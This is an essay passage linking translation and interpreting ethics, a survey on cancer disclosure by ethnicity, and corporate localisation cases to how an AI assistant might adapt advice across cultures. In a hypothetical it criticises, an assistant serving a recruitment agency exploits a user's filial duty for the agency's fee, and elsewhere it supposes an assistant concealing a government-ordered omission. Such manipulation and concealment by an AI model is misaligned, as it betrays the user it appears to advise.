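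Loyalty also leaves the translator to decide who gives way, as Nord found when she translated Reiß and Vermeer. Their German text uses masculine forms for translators. This made her uncomfortable, and inclusive language had become an issue for English-speaking readers, but she knew that both authors were sceptical of it. She kept most of the masculine forms, avoided them where she could do so without drawing attention, and explained the compromise in her preface, where readers who object to a "he" can find out why it is there.

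Nord and Berger treated their readers less as equals in one respect. When a passage allowed two interpretations, they usually chose one, because they thought lay readers could not judge between them. They considered this loyal as long as they disclosed the choice, for example in a footnote. That reasoning works for a disputed line of Greek, but it works badly for the woman with the job offer, who knows far more about her parents than any adviser does and is better able to choose between interpretations of her duty.

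### Translations that show themselves and translations that hide

A preface is only possible where readers know they are reading a translation. Juliane House, a German linguist, used this condition to distinguish overt from covert translation. In an overt translation, such as a foreign president's speech in a newspaper, the source culture remains plainly present. House (2001), in *Translation Quality Assessment*, compares its readers to eavesdroppers, who can appreciate what the text does for its original audience while knowing that they are not that audience. A covert translation is meant to pass as an original. Washing machine instructions are an example, since their readers don't care whether they were first written in Korean.

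In a covert translation, the translator applies what House calls a cultural filter, adjusting the text to the new readers' habits of communication. She and others had found, for instance, that German and English speakers differ in how direct and explicit they are and how much they rely on routine phrases. A translator may therefore change much of the wording so that the text serves the same purpose. House regards covert translation as "more deceptive" than overt translation because the reader sees no sign of these changes.

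House accepts the deception but restricts the filter. Translators should base it on research into how the two cultures differ, and should assume the cultures are compatible unless they have evidence otherwise. If they apply it arbitrarily, she calls the result a covert version rather than a translation. She objects to skopos theory on similar grounds. Because the translator may take or leave an "offer", the theory gives no way to distinguish a translation from a new text with a new purpose. But she admits that her own standard is hard to meet, since norms change and research on them lags behind.

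In these terms, the domesticated reply to the woman is covert. House's restrictions would rule out many changes a developer might be tempted to make, such as giving parents more weight in every Korean answer because Koreans are said to value family. But her assumption of compatibility would also leave the model's original weighting in place until someone had evidence against it. House suspected that as companies produced more texts for many countries at once, the supposedly universal style would really be Anglo-American.

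Covert translation does little harm in a washing machine manual, because the owner and the translator want the same thing. The risk grows when the client wants something the reader might refuse, and when a hidden change could affect a decision.

### What an interpreter may do

Interpreters face these conflicts with everyone in the room. A hospital interpreter works between a doctor and a patient who take turns as author and audience, and there is no time for a preface. American guidance for health interpreters usually distinguishes four roles:

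| Role | What the interpreter does | When it is appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Conduit | Repeats in one language what someone said in the other, adding and omitting nothing | By default |
| Clarifier | Explains a term that has no equivalent, or asks what a speaker meant | When a word or idea may cause confusion |
| Cultural broker | Helps each side to understand the custom or belief behind a remark | When a cultural difference is causing a misunderstanding |
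| Advocate | Acts on the patient's behalf | When health, well-being or dignity is at risk |

Think Cultural Health's *Working with an Interpreter*, a guide from the US health department, treats being a conduit, who relays what each person says, as the interpreter's basic role. No interpreter can keep to this role entirely, because words and concepts don't correspond one to one across languages and the interpreter's presence affects the conversation (CHIA, 2017, the Californian standards for healthcare interpreters). But it remains a useful starting point because it leaves the doctor and patient in charge of what they say.

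In the United States, the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC) has similar rules. Its *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005) requires accuracy so that the parties can "know precisely what each speaker has said". Accuracy includes the spirit of a message and its cultural context, so it doesn't require a word-for-word rendering. NCIHC also tells interpreters in its code of ethics to remain impartial and not to counsel, advise or project their own beliefs.

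A cultural broker may therefore explain, but has to do it openly. In the steps CHIA sets out, the interpreter interrupts, warns both sides that they may be misunderstanding each other, and suggests what the cultural difficulty might be. The interpreter then helps the patient explain the idea to the doctor, or the doctor explain the medical idea to the patient. This is close to Appiah's thick translation, except that the person whose custom needs explaining is present and can correct the explanation. A broker who rewords a blunt question without telling anyone has applied House's filter.

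Advocacy is the most disputed role. Kontrimas, Langan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreter Advocacy in Healthcare Encounters*, explain that clarifying and brokering still serve communication, while an advocate promotes a course of action instead of helping others communicate. The national standards permit advocacy to protect someone from serious harm or to correct mistreatment or abuse. Kontrimas and colleagues confine the first use to rare cases in which the harm is imminent and less intrusive steps have failed. They also criticise well-meaning interpreters who take over the conversation or give medical advice, because patients have a right to speak for themselves. CHIA leaves advocacy to each interpreter's judgement, partly because a doctor may resent it and treat the patient worse.

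CHIA considers a case in which a patient tells the interpreter something important and adds that the doctor must not know. An English-speaking patient could have kept the same secret, which is a good reason for the interpreter to stay silent. But the secret might endanger the patient, and the interpreter lacks the medical knowledge to tell whether it does. The interpreter's own view of what would be best for the patient doesn't settle the matter. CHIA suggests asking why the patient is worried and encouraging them to speak to the doctor. The interpreter can also offer to pass the information on with the patient's consent, or keep it confidential.

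### Whether to tell a patient that she is dying

The roles are harder to separate when the family wants to keep a diagnosis from the patient. Imagine an elderly Korean American woman whose cancer has spread. Her doctor intends to tell her everything, but before the appointment her son asks the interpreter to leave out the word "cancer" because he believes the news would take away her hope.

If the interpreter says "a growth" instead, the mother will make decisions based on something the doctor never said. This breaks the rule on accuracy, even though the son might call it cultural sensitivity. Repeating the doctor's words without warning is accurate but may cause harm that a cultural broker could have prevented. The interpreter can't explain the disagreement in front of the mother either, because that would give the diagnosis away. It would be better to tell the son beforehand that an interpreter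 has to convey whatever the doctor says, and to urge him to take his request to the doctor.

The doctor may then ask the interpreter what Korean patients usually want. In *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues put a version of this question to 800 people aged 65 or over in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. They described an imaginary patient with incurable cancer and asked whether the doctor should tell the patient about the cancer, and that he or she will probably die. They also asked whether the doctor, the family or the patient should decide about life support.

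| Group | Tell the patient about the cancer | Tell the patient that death is likely | Let the patient decide about life support |
|---|---|---|---|
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% |
| African American | 88% | 63% | 60% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% |

For the African American figure in the first column, the paper's summary gives 88% and its results section gives 89%. At least 90% of every group wanted the doctor to tell the family. 57% of Korean Americans and 45% of Mexican Americans thought the family should decide about life support. After accounting for schooling, income and other factors, Blackhall and colleagues still found that ethnicity was the main factor related to people's answers. So the son's request isn't eccentric, and a doctor who has never heard of such a preference could easily misread him.

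Yet the figures are a poor guide to what his mother would want. A doctor who followed the majority of Korean Americans would not tell her about the cancer, but 94 of the 200 (47%) favoured telling the patient. Most Mexican Americans favoured telling the patient, but 70 of the 200 did not.

Based on the survey, a doctor who told every patient the diagnosis would go against the views of about 226 of the 800 people. A doctor who followed the majority in each group would withhold it only from Korean Americans, and the number would fall to about 214. This separate rule for one ethnic group would satisfy 12 more people out of 800.

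Adapting to each group helps more with the other questions, but it still goes against many people's views. Telling every patient that death is likely would go against the views of about 370 people, and following each group's majority would reduce this to 302. Letting every patient decide about life support would go against the views of about 412. Following each group's most common answer would reduce this to 346, including more than half of the Mexican Americans, whose most common answer had only 45% support. These totals assume the four groups are the same size, which they are not in any real hospital.

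More detail about a patient would help, though not enough. Among Korean Americans over 80, only 25% favoured telling the patient about the cancer, compared with 52% of younger ones, so the majority view changes with age. Mexican Americans who spoke more English and mixed more with "Anglos" were more likely to favour telling (83% against 60%), but no more likely to want the patient to decide about life support. Among European Americans, 81% of Protestants thought the doctor should tell a patient that death was likely, compared with 61% of the rest.

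Blackhall and colleagues offered Korean and Mexican American respondents an interview in English or in their first language, and all of them chose their first language. An adviser who knew only that a Korean American respondent was speaking Korean therefore could not have told whether that person belonged to the 47% or the 53%.

The survey has limits. The participants were all visitors to senior centres in one part of California, and the researchers filled quotas instead of drawing a random sample. They also asked what a doctor should do for patients in general, and people may want more or less information about their own illness than they would recommend for others. The results are also three decades old, and opinion on this subject can change quickly. In 1961, 90% of American doctors in one survey did not tell patients that they had cancer. In a 1979 repeat of that survey, 97% made it their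 policy to tell them.

Blackhall and colleagues recommended that doctors ask patients whether they want to know about their illness and take part in decisions, or would rather leave both to their family. They argued that this broadens respect for autonomy, since a patient who hands the decision to her family has still made a choice. Insisting that she hear everything could be another way of assuming the doctor knows best.

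Being asked may itself distress someone who believes that the family should carry the whole burden, though. The question also has to come early, because a doctor who asks "Would you like to know your results?" with the results on the desk has already hinted at bad news. And the mother may answer differently with her son in the room. Still, a doctor can reduce these problems with timing and tact, which won't correct a guess about the mother's wishes based on her surname.

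The doctor should ask every patient the question. In the survey, 26 of the 200 European Americans did not think a doctor should tell the patient about the cancer, and a doctor who asked only Korean patients would not learn what those people wanted.

### What this means for an assistant

None of these writers had AI models in mind, and an assistant can give advice, which an interpreter is forbidden to do. But an assistant, like a translator, has to serve more than one party. The developer writes the behaviour specification, so its role is somewhat like the author's. The client may be the developer, a business that builds on the model or, in some cases, a government. The user reads the answer, usually without seeing the client's instructions.

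Suppose the woman with the job offer is talking to an assistant on the website of a recruitment agency, which earns a fee if she accepts. The agency has instructed the assistant to present the job in a way that suits each candidate's culture. The assistant works out that her parents matter a great deal to her, and tells her that a foreign salary would be a fine way to repay them. This may be true, and it is certainly well adapted to her culture, but the assistant has used her sense of duty to benefit the agency, while she thinks she has found someone who understands her family.

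Vermeer's rule would count this as a success if she took the job and never complained. Nord's principle would not, because it limits the purposes that a translator may accept. It still lets the agency choose the assistant's tone, restrict it to questions about the job, and even have it argue for accepting, as long as the woman can tell that she is hearing the agency's case. But the agency can't have the assistant pose as an impartial adviser or hide a fact that she needs for her decision, such as a clause that makes her repay her moving costs if she leaves early. A notice at the foot of the page saying that answers "may reflect commercial interests" would not fix this, for the same reason that a preface could not have redeemed the Croatian *Astérix*.

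So the woman needs to know who the client is before she can judge how to take the advice. An interpreter's client is often obvious, since patients can usually see who brought the interpreter in. But an assistant may sound just as friendly whether it works for a careers charity, a recruitment agency or an employer, and she may not be able to tell which unless it says so.

The survey suggests that when part of the answer depends on her own values, the assistant could ask whether she regards the move as her own decision or one for the whole family. Writing in Korean doesn't show how much weight she gives to her parents' wishes, and the assistant should be as ready to ask someone who writes in English. It needn't ask if she only wants to know about visas or has already made her view clear. If she ignores the question, it can give its advice and state its assumption in one sentence so that she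 can correct it.

Her parents will have to live with what she decides, but they are not the author, the client or the reader, so Nord's principle does not cover them. A hospital interpreter can suggest that a worried son talk to the doctor, but the assistant hears about the parents only from their daughter. It can ask her what they have said, or help her find out, but it should be careful about telling her what parents like hers must want.

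## What does the localisation industry change, and what does it leave alone?

A translation brief usually covers one text and one set of readers. A software company may need the same program in forty languages, with more to follow, and reworking the whole program for each one would be impractical. The localisation industry therefore decides in advance which parts will vary between markets and keeps them separate from the rest.

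### How a program is prepared for other countries

Engineers call this preparation internationalisation. Suppose an English program has a menu item that reads "Keyboard shortcuts". A programmer in a hurry might type those words directly into the code that draws the menu. NLnet's *Best Practices l10n i18n*, guidance from a Dutch foundation that funds open-source software, recommends replacing them with an instruction to look up the right text for the user's locale. The text goes into a separate file, which a translator can edit without touching the code. If this is done properly, adding a language may only mean adding a file. W3C describes English-only websites whose owners skipped this step and had to rebuild them from scratch because the English was embedded in the code.

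The company also has to define its locales. A locale usually combines a language with a place, because the language alone is not specific enough. For example, Google's instructions tell developers who put its maps on their own sites that a search for "Toledo" finds the city in Ohio if they have set the region to the United States, and the one in Spain if they have set it to Spain. Some locales are very broad. Google's list of languages separates Australian from British English, but has a single entry for all Latin American Spanish.

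Translators then work through the files, rewriting jokes and slogans that would fall flat. Finally, people who know the market try out the product and find mistakes that nobody could see in the file, such as a German label that is too long for its button, or "Open" translated as an adjective when the button needed a verb.

The method works very well for dates. A program can store 5 December 2026 and display it as 05/12/2026 in Britain and 12/05/2026 in the United States. The setting is easy to find, changing it affects only the display, and any local reviewer can tell whether the result is right.

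Menu text is a little harder. A programmer might build the sentence "You have 3 files" from three pieces, which the translator receives as separate entries. But Polish uses one form of "files" after 3 and another after 5, so no single translation of "files" works for both. The translator needs the whole sentence, and W3C tells programmers to take care when they join pieces of text.

In *The Moving Text* (2004), Pym compared the industry's ideas with those of translation scholars. He thought the industry defined translation too narrowly, by the breaks it could identify in a product. He also saw a limit to internationalisation. A product with nothing local left in it might be ideal to distribute, but it could convey as little as a message sent into space. An assistant would have the same problem if it told everyone with a job offer abroad to weigh the options carefully and talk to the people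 they love. That advice would offend nobody in any country, but it wouldn't help the woman in the earlier example decide.

### Green peppers for broccoli

Some changes appear throughout a product and still do little harm. In Pixar's 2015 film *Inside Out*, a small girl called Riley refuses to eat broccoli. Japanese children don't generally mind broccoli, but many hate green peppers, so Pixar gave Riley peppers in the Japanese version. The studio could have changed only the dialogue, but it redrew the vegetable wherever it appeared (SoraNews24, 2015).

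No government asked for this, and a Disney representative said that the studio wanted to help Japanese audiences relate to the film. Its director, Pete Docter, explained in a press release that some of the content would not make sense in other countries, and HuffPost reported 28 graphic changes across 45 shots in the various versions. Viewers could therefore find out about the changes. Only the dubbed version had peppers, so anyone in Japan who preferred the original could watch it with subtitles.

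The peppers are a better case for Nida's dynamic equivalence than the hearty handshake was. The scene needs a food that disgusts a child, and peppers do that in Japan. Riley's father still coaxes her and she still refuses, so their relationship hasn't changed. The studio could also test the substitution by asking Japanese children which foods they dislike.

### The bomb that Japanese players could not set off

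Video games are harder to adapt because the player's choices carry part of the meaning. In *Game Localization*, O'Hagan and Mangiron (2013) set out to analyse the adaptation of games as a form of translation, drawing on research about games. They had earlier called this "transcreation", a word that suggests more freedom to rewrite than "translation" does.

*Fallout 3*, a 2008 game by the American company Bethesda, is set after a nuclear war. One town, Megaton, has an unexploded atomic bomb at its centre, and a character called Mr Burke urges the player to set it off. According to GameSpot's *Fallout 3 de-nuked in Japan*, which translated Bethesda's Japanese announcement, the company removed Burke and the option to destroy the town from the Japanese version. It also renamed a weapon, presumably the "Fat Man", a launcher that shares its name with the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

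Accounts differ on who wanted the changes. TechRadar's *Japan: Fallout 3 atomic bomb scenes cut* blamed Japanese censors, but its details came from Kotaku's *Bethesda Censors Fallout 3 For Japan*, which attributed the changes to Bethesda. Before the release, Bethesda published a notice about how the Japanese version differed from the North American one. Kotaku's impression was that Japanese players were mostly disappointed.

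Survivors of two atomic bombings were still alive in Japan, and a company might reasonably decline to sell them, or their grandchildren, the chance to destroy a town with a nuclear bomb for fun. But the cut also affected players who would never have done it. In the original, a player who spares Megaton has turned down an offer to destroy it. Japanese players never received that offer, so we can't infer anything about them from the fact that they spared the town.

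Bethesda kept the nuclear wasteland but removed one action players could take in it. An assistant advising the woman with the job offer could do something similar. It might discuss her parents, the salary and the one-year contract at length without mentioning that she could go even if her parents objected. This would take away one of her options, without a notice like the one Bethesda gave.

### Borders that depend on who is looking

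Maps are technically easy to localise, because a company can store names and borders as data and show each country the version it wants. Microsoft once removed maps from its operating system instead, after India complained about the Kashmir border on a small time-zone map in Windows 95. *MapWatch* (Soeller, Karahalios and colleagues, 2016) tells this story as background to its study of what companies did later.

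They built a system that collected map images from Google and Microsoft's Bing as viewers in 250 countries and territories would see them. Paid workers online then checked the images for altered borders. In 2015 Soeller and colleagues found seven places where the border depended on the viewer's country. In Google's version for mainland China, the country's territory was about 21% larger by pixel count than in other versions, mostly because of a line enclosing much of the South China Sea. Their findings and Google's later statements include these examples from Google Maps:

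| Place | Viewers in particular countries | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Crimea (2015) | Russia: a solid border with Ukraine. Ukraine: no border | A dashed border |
| Persian Gulf (2015) | Thirteen Arab countries: "Arabian Gulf" | "Persian Gulf" |
| Gulf of Mexico (2025) | United States: "Gulf of America". Mexico: "Gulf of Mexico" | Both names |
| Western Sahara (2025) | Morocco: no Western Sahara | Western Sahara, with a dotted border |

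Governments prompt much of this localisation. PhoneArena's *Google Maps could show political borders based on geographical location* quotes a Google director as saying that the company stays neutral in disputes but follows local legislation in its local versions. *Google Maps has renamed 'Lake America' for users in the US* (Schoon, 2026) reports that Google relabelled Lake Ontario "Lake America" for users in the United States in August 2026, after an executive order.

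Law alone doesn't seem to explain everything. infoDOCKET's *Google Redraws the Borders on Maps Depending on Who's Looking* quotes a Washington Post report that diplomats, policymakers and Google executives also influence the company's maps. Soeller and colleagues noted that Google drew the South China Sea as Beijing wished even though it had withdrawn its services from China in 2010. Microsoft did a good deal of business in China but did not change that part of Bing's map.

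Google has sometimes told users that what its maps show depends on where they are. Its *Gulf of America name change in the U.S* explained who would see which name and how the company determines a person's location. But in 2015 Soeller and colleagues found nothing on Google's map itself to show that other versions existed, and no way for an ordinary user to choose one. Google's help page *Understand country borders and names* explains that a dashed line marks a disputed border, but not that people in some countries may see a different line or none.

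This silence also makes it hard to establish what a company has done. In 2025, after press reports that the border of Western Sahara had disappeared for Moroccan users, Google replied that people in Morocco had never seen it (Free Malaysia Today's *Google denies removing W.Sahara border for Morocco users* (2025)). But Soeller and colleagues had found that the border was shown differently to Moroccan users on Bing, not on Google. They may have missed the difference on Google because they examined the maps at only one level of detail, or Google may have changed its map later and lost track of the change. Outsiders can't tell which without a public record of changes.

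Showing people in two countries different borders does more harm than showing them different vegetables, because they have to deal with each other. A Russian and a Ukrainian who looked up Crimea in 2015 would each have seen a map that matched their own government's position, with no sign of a dispute. The dashed line is more informative but not neutral, since some governments deny that a dispute exists. Google Earth, a separate product, went further and gave users 17 lines of text on the status of Arunachal Pradesh, which India governs and China claims. Those notes serve roughly the purpose Appiah wanted notes on a proverb to serve.

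### An episode missing from Saudi Arabia

In October 2018 Netflix released an episode of *Patriot Act* in which the American comedian Hasan Minhaj criticised the Saudi crown prince over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi and the war in Yemen. The Saudi communications regulator demanded its removal, and Netflix removed the episode only in Saudi Arabia. Netflix's *Environmental Social Governance* (2020) lists the removal under 2019, but the Associated Press's *Netflix criticized for yanking comedian's episode in Saudi Arabia* dates it to December 2018, shortly before it became public.

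The regulator relied on a cybercrime law that forbids material "impinging on public order, religious values, public morals, and privacy". Minhaj's offence was criticising a ruler, though some of the law's wording sounds like a request to respect local culture. Prosecutors had used the same law to imprison Saudi activists and poets, who also belonged to that culture. A company that agrees to respect "local values" therefore has to ask who defines them.

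Netflix said it had acted because of a valid legal request and not because of the episode's content, a thin distinction when the request was about the content. The company had a better defence in how little it removed. The rest of the series stayed up, and *Netflix Pulls TV Show From Saudi Arabia* (Stampler, 2019) reported that people there could still watch the episode on YouTube. Minhaj mocked the ban for making the episode trend while leaving it on YouTube.

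The public learned of the removal from the Financial Times. None of these reports mentions a notice to Saudi subscribers. PEN America, a group that defends writers, accepted that Netflix might feel it had to comply, but wanted it to be open about such decisions and to state its opposition to them. In February 2020 Netflix published a list of all nine titles it had removed at a government's demand, five of them in Singapore. It has reported removals each year since, and for 2025 it listed three films in Vietnam and a series in Mexico.

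Netflix removed the entire second episode, so a subscriber might at least notice that it was missing. If a government required an AI assistant to leave out the same criticism, the assistant could still write fluent paragraphs about Khashoggi's career and death. The answer would look complete, so the user would have no reason to look for the missing criticism on YouTube.

### Why there is no file of values

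All these companies could find what they wanted to change. Pixar could list the shots with broccoli in them, and Netflix could take down one episode. A language model has no labelled entry for how much a daughter owes her parents. Training adjusts the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that together determine each word it produces. The numbers that shape its answer to the woman also help it write recipes and letters to landlords.

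The closest thing to a text file is the developer's written instructions to the model. A developer could keep one set for each locale and, in some of them, tell the model to give more weight to family obligations. But how the model interprets that instruction depends on its training. It might become more considerate about the woman's parents, as intended. But because family obligation also comes into other cases, it might become readier to tell a man to lend his cousin money he can't spare, or slower to tell a teenager to get help when her father hits her. The developer could add exceptions, but only for cases it had thought of. Further training on local examples carries a similar risk, because it alters numbers that the model also uses for other questions.

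Testing is harder as well. A reviewer can read every line of a menu file, but can only sample the answers a model might give. If all the sampled questions are about jobs abroad, the reviewer won't learn how the model handles the teenager's case.

Gaps are also harder to see in a model than in translated software. Well-made software falls back on a default where a translation is missing, as NLnet recommends, so a Korean user may notice the gap from an English phrase in a Korean menu. A model falls back on its original weighting where the local instructions run out, but it still answers in fluent Korean, so the user doesn't get that clue.

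Pym wrote before assistants of this kind existed, as did O'Hagan and Mangiron, so this part of the comparison is an inference from how language models work. It suggests that a developer who changes one answer should check many others, but it doesn't show that adapting a model is impossible.

### What an AI developer could borrow

Software companies try to decide what will stay fixed before they enter their first foreign market, because later changes cost more. An AI developer has another reason to decide early. If it waits until a government or a large customer asks for an exception, it will have to decide under pressure, when refusing could lose it a market. For the woman's assistant, the fixed core might include accurate visa rules, a warning about any contract term that could trap her, and a mention of every lawful option she has. OpenAI's rule against changing the balance of facts is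 an example of such an early decision.

Local reviewers are still necessary, but one per country is not enough. The disappointed *Fallout* players show that people may not want the protection that a company or a censor has chosen for them. A developer testing advice about leaving home should ask parents whose children have emigrated, daughters who left and daughters who stayed. It should show them the original answer beside the adapted one so that they can see what was removed. They should also read answers that the developer did not mean to change.

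The developer should record what it changed, for which locale, at whose request and why. Bethesda's notice to players is a modest example. A model's developer can't list every altered answer, but it can publish the local instructions and a set of sample questions with the answers before and after the change. Outsiders could then check a claim like Google's about Western Sahara.

Users need to hear about an omission at the point where it affects them. Netflix's list is useful to journalists, but it appears in a report for investors, which few subscribers in Riyadh will read. Soeller and colleagues proposed that personalised services should at least reveal that they personalise and give users some control over it. Amazon's map service for businesses is a partial example. It shows disputed borders as dashed lines by default, and a business that wants one country's view has to select it. The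 business therefore chooses deliberately, but the person reading the map may never know about the choice.

A notice matters when people might act differently if they knew what was missing, so the green peppers don't need one. But suppose the law where the woman lives forbids the assistant to explain how an adult daughter can get a passport without her father's consent. The assistant should tell her that there is something about passports it can't discuss there, so that she knows to ask elsewhere. If the government forbids that notice too, the developer has to decide whether she is better off with an assistant that hides the omission or with no assistant at all.

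## Can a value be carried into another culture and remain the same value?

Pixar could replace broccoli with green peppers because the scene only needed a food that children dislike. It is harder to say what must stay the same when a moral idea moves between cultures. Philosophers have argued about whether such ideas can be translated at all, while anthropologists and political scientists have studied how particular norms, or shared standards of behaviour, move from one society to another.

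### MacIntyre and the second first language

The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) that people always reason about justice from within a tradition. By a tradition he meant an argument that a community carries on over generations, with its own texts, examples and practices. Moral words get their meaning from that argument, so someone who pairs a word with its nearest equivalent in another language may lose much of its meaning without noticing.

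One of MacIntyre's examples is a town that Irish speakers knew as Doire Columcille, after St Columba's oak grove, and English settlers called Londonderry, after the city whose merchants had been given the land. Both names refer to the same place, but one ties it to a saint and the other to a legal grant. According to *More about MacIntyre* (2006), an online discussion of his work, the Irish in 1700 did not have the concept of a "right", and the English did not understand why the place was sacred.

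A modern reader can follow both sides in ordinary English. MacIntyre thought modern languages are easy to translate into one another because using them requires so little shared background. But he also thought that people who share so little background cannot settle their major disagreements by reasoning.

MacIntyre thought that an outsider could understand another tradition by learning it as a "second first language", much as a child learns a first one. *A second "first language"* (2023), a blog post, contrasts this with using a phrasebook. A tourist who can say "Wo sind die Toiletten?" will find the toilets but can do little else in German, while a real speaker can use words in situations that nobody has taught them. In a passage reproduced by Mars Hill Audio, MacIntyre says that understanding another tradition means trying to supply "the kind of account which an adherent would give". He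 argued that only people who know both languages in this way can tell what fails to translate.

### Davidson's objection

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson (1974) attacked the idea that whole peoples might think in concepts that others cannot grasp. He argued that if we could translate nothing a people said, we would have no grounds for attributing complex beliefs to them, or even for calling the sounds speech. But if we can translate enough to explain how their concepts differ from ours, the difference isn't total. He pointed out that the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who thought that Hopi and English could not be "calibrated", used English to convey what Hopi sentences meant.

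Davidson's argument rests on how people interpret one another. Suppose a ketch sails past and your companion admires the "yawl". Both boats have two masts, so he may have mistaken one for the other, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You can decide only by assuming that he is right about most other things, including that there is a boat in front of you. Davidson called this assumption charity and held that nobody can understand anyone else without it. He accepted that translation can fail in places, because the sentences that do translate let us locate the failures.

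According to Cooper's *MacIntyre's Theory of Translation and Enquiry* (2015), MacIntyre expressed "polite surprise" that anyone thought this argument applied to him. The philosopher John Haldane was not so easily satisfied, because MacIntyre wrote at length, and informatively, about the cultures that he said resisted translation. MacIntyre replied that each language has its own standards for a good translation, so speakers of one may accept a version that speakers of the other reject. Cooper, who defends MacIntyre overall, doubts that this reply is enough, because we must already share some standards with the other side, such as consistency, to recognise theirs as standards at all.

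Davidson seems right that outsiders can understand any human value. But his argument doesn't show that a short English phrase will capture a particular value, or that the people who hold that value would accept the translation.

### What "respect for parents" leaves out

Confucian filial piety (*xiao*) is a useful test because English has an easy substitute, "respect for parents". Almost everyone approves of respect for parents, so a developer might list it as a value all cultures share.

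The *Analects*, a collection of sayings attributed to Confucius and his followers, requires much more. Confucius complains that people think it is enough to feed their parents, although they feed their dogs and horses too. He wants reverence, and says the hard part is the expression on one's face. The duties continue after the parents die, with proper burial, sacrifices and three years of mourning. He defends the three years by noting that a child spends about that long in its parents' arms. The later *Mencius* treats having no descendants as the worst failure of filial duty, and the *Classic of Filial Piety* connects serving one's parents with serving a ruler.

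"Respect for parents" leaves out the debt, the rites, the descendants and the link with political order. It also adds the modern English sense of respect, which is compatible with a polite refusal, as in "I respect your view, but I'm going." A filial child may also object, but the *Analects* expects the child to do so gently and to stay reverent if the parents do not listen. The *Classic of Filial Piety* goes further and requires a son to oppose a father who is about to do wrong.

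The texts bear on the case of the woman with the job offer. The *Analects* advises against travelling far while one's parents are alive, but adds that anyone who does travel should have a definite destination. The *Classic of Filial Piety* describes filial piety as complete when one makes a name for oneself and so brings honour to one's parents. Her parents could quote the *Analects*, and she could answer with the *Classic*. Both were written mainly with sons in mind, and by later custom a married daughter owed these duties chiefly to her husband's parents. A family that expects its eldest daughter to stay nearby has therefore already adapted the tradition.

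Plain English can explain all of this, as Davidson would expect, but MacIntyre is right about the short phrase. Someone who knew only "respect for parents" would not guess that remaining childless could count as disrespect. Even with a longer explanation, an outsider wouldn't know how to judge new cases, such as whether a nightly video call and a monthly bank transfer can make up for living abroad. People raised in the tradition disagree about that, but they know which considerations matter. A language model is trained on far more than a phrasebook, but its ability to quote Confucius does not show that it can judge such cases as an adherent would.

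Davidson also argues that when other people seem to think differently from us, no general principle can settle whether they have different concepts or different beliefs. Suppose the woman and an American colleague both say that they respect their parents, but only the colleague thinks respect allows leaving against their wishes. They may mean different things by "respect", or they may disagree about what respect requires. A developer who accepts the first explanation will see a change in the assistant's advice as a better translation, but if the second is right, the same change takes the parents' side in a dispute.

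### How women's rights were put into local terms

Activists have had to deal with this problem in practice. The American anthropologist Sally Engle Merry studied how they carried ideas about women's rights from United Nations meetings into towns and villages. In *Human Rights and Gender Violence* (2006), she called the process vernacularisation, meaning that people recast a global norm in local terms.

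Merry and Rachel Stern described a case from Hong Kong that also concerned daughters. In the rural New Territories, customary rules that the colonial government had preserved kept women from inheriting land. Some women who had lost family property at first blamed particular male relatives. Activists and politicians helped them present the loss as discrimination against women, and the women sang traditional laments with new words at their protests. Their opponents defended the rules as Chinese tradition, but the legislature changed them in 1994. The laments made the claim sound familiar without weakening it, because the women were still demanding the right to inherit.

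Merry placed such adaptations on a range from replication to hybrid forms. In replication, the imported idea or institution stays mostly the same, and local culture mainly changes how it is presented. A women's refuge that followed a foreign model closely but had local staff and posters would be near this end. In a hybrid, local and imported institutions merge, sometimes uneasily. One of her examples is the *nari adalat*, or women's court, in India. Village women hear family disputes in a setting that resembles a traditional council, but they also draw on state law and ideas about women's rights.

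Peggy Levitt, an American sociologist, and Merry then compared women's organisations in Peru, China, India and the United States in "Vernacularization on the Ground" (2009). They found that the same global ideas took different forms depending on what was already there in each place. An organisation in Lima could connect women's rights with liberation theology, a Catholic movement concerned with the poor. Activists in Beijing could appeal to the state's official commitment to gender equality, but had to be careful not to appear to oppose the state. Activists in Baroda, India, could build on the country's own women's movement.

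Human rights do not travel only from the West to everyone else, and activists in New York had to adapt them too. *Law From Below*, by Merry, Levitt and colleagues, describes how these activists used human rights as a political resource, although the United States has long been ambivalent about applying them at home. Their use of human rights was diffuse and far from the formal system of human rights law.

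Levitt and Merry also identified a dilemma. People accept a norm more easily when it is put in familiar terms, but it is then less likely to challenge how they live. A less familiar version may meet more resistance but could change more in the long run. Nida's handshake involved a similar tradeoff, though without anyone's safety at stake.

Suppose a campaign against domestic violence tells men that a good husband does not beat the mother of his sons. Many people who reject equality between the sexes might agree, and some women would be safer. But the slogan does not protect a wife who has only daughters. Asking whether a translated norm protects the same people and forbids the same acts as the original therefore helps show whether it is still the same norm. Agreement alone is a poor measure, because people may be agreeing to a norm that protects fewer people or forbids less.

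### Grafting and pruning in South-East Asia

Governments adapt norms as well. *How Ideas Spread* (Acharya, 2004) studies how the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) responded to two foreign ideas in the 1990s. Acharya uses "localisation" to mean that local people actively rebuild a foreign idea to fit their own beliefs and practices, which differs from the software industry's use of the term. They may graft the idea onto an existing norm, and they may prune parts that do not fit.

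The term comes from historians of the region. According to them, South-East Asian rulers sought out Indian ideas about kingship because these ideas strengthened their authority, but they also kept their older belief in a ruler's innate spiritual energy. Thai shrines placed Buddhist deities beside local spirits. The borrowers chose what to take, which we can easily miss if we picture them as passive pupils of a foreign teacher.

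The first idea in Acharya's study was "common security", which came from Cold War Europe. Its supporters wanted rivals to seek safety together, through shared institutions and arms control, instead of by threatening one another. Soviet, Canadian and Australian leaders proposed something similar for Asia and the Pacific, modelled on a European body. ASEAN's members were wary. Ali Alatas, a former Indonesian foreign minister, later said, "You cannot just take European institutions and plant them in Asia".

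A network of South-East Asian research institutes then took up the idea, which became "cooperative security" in discussions with Western scholars. This version still included rivals and rejected deterrence, but it dropped the legalistic measures and the link between regional security and how governments behaved at home. In 1994 the idea led to a security organisation, the ASEAN Regional Forum, which included China, Russia and the United States and followed ASEAN's informal methods.

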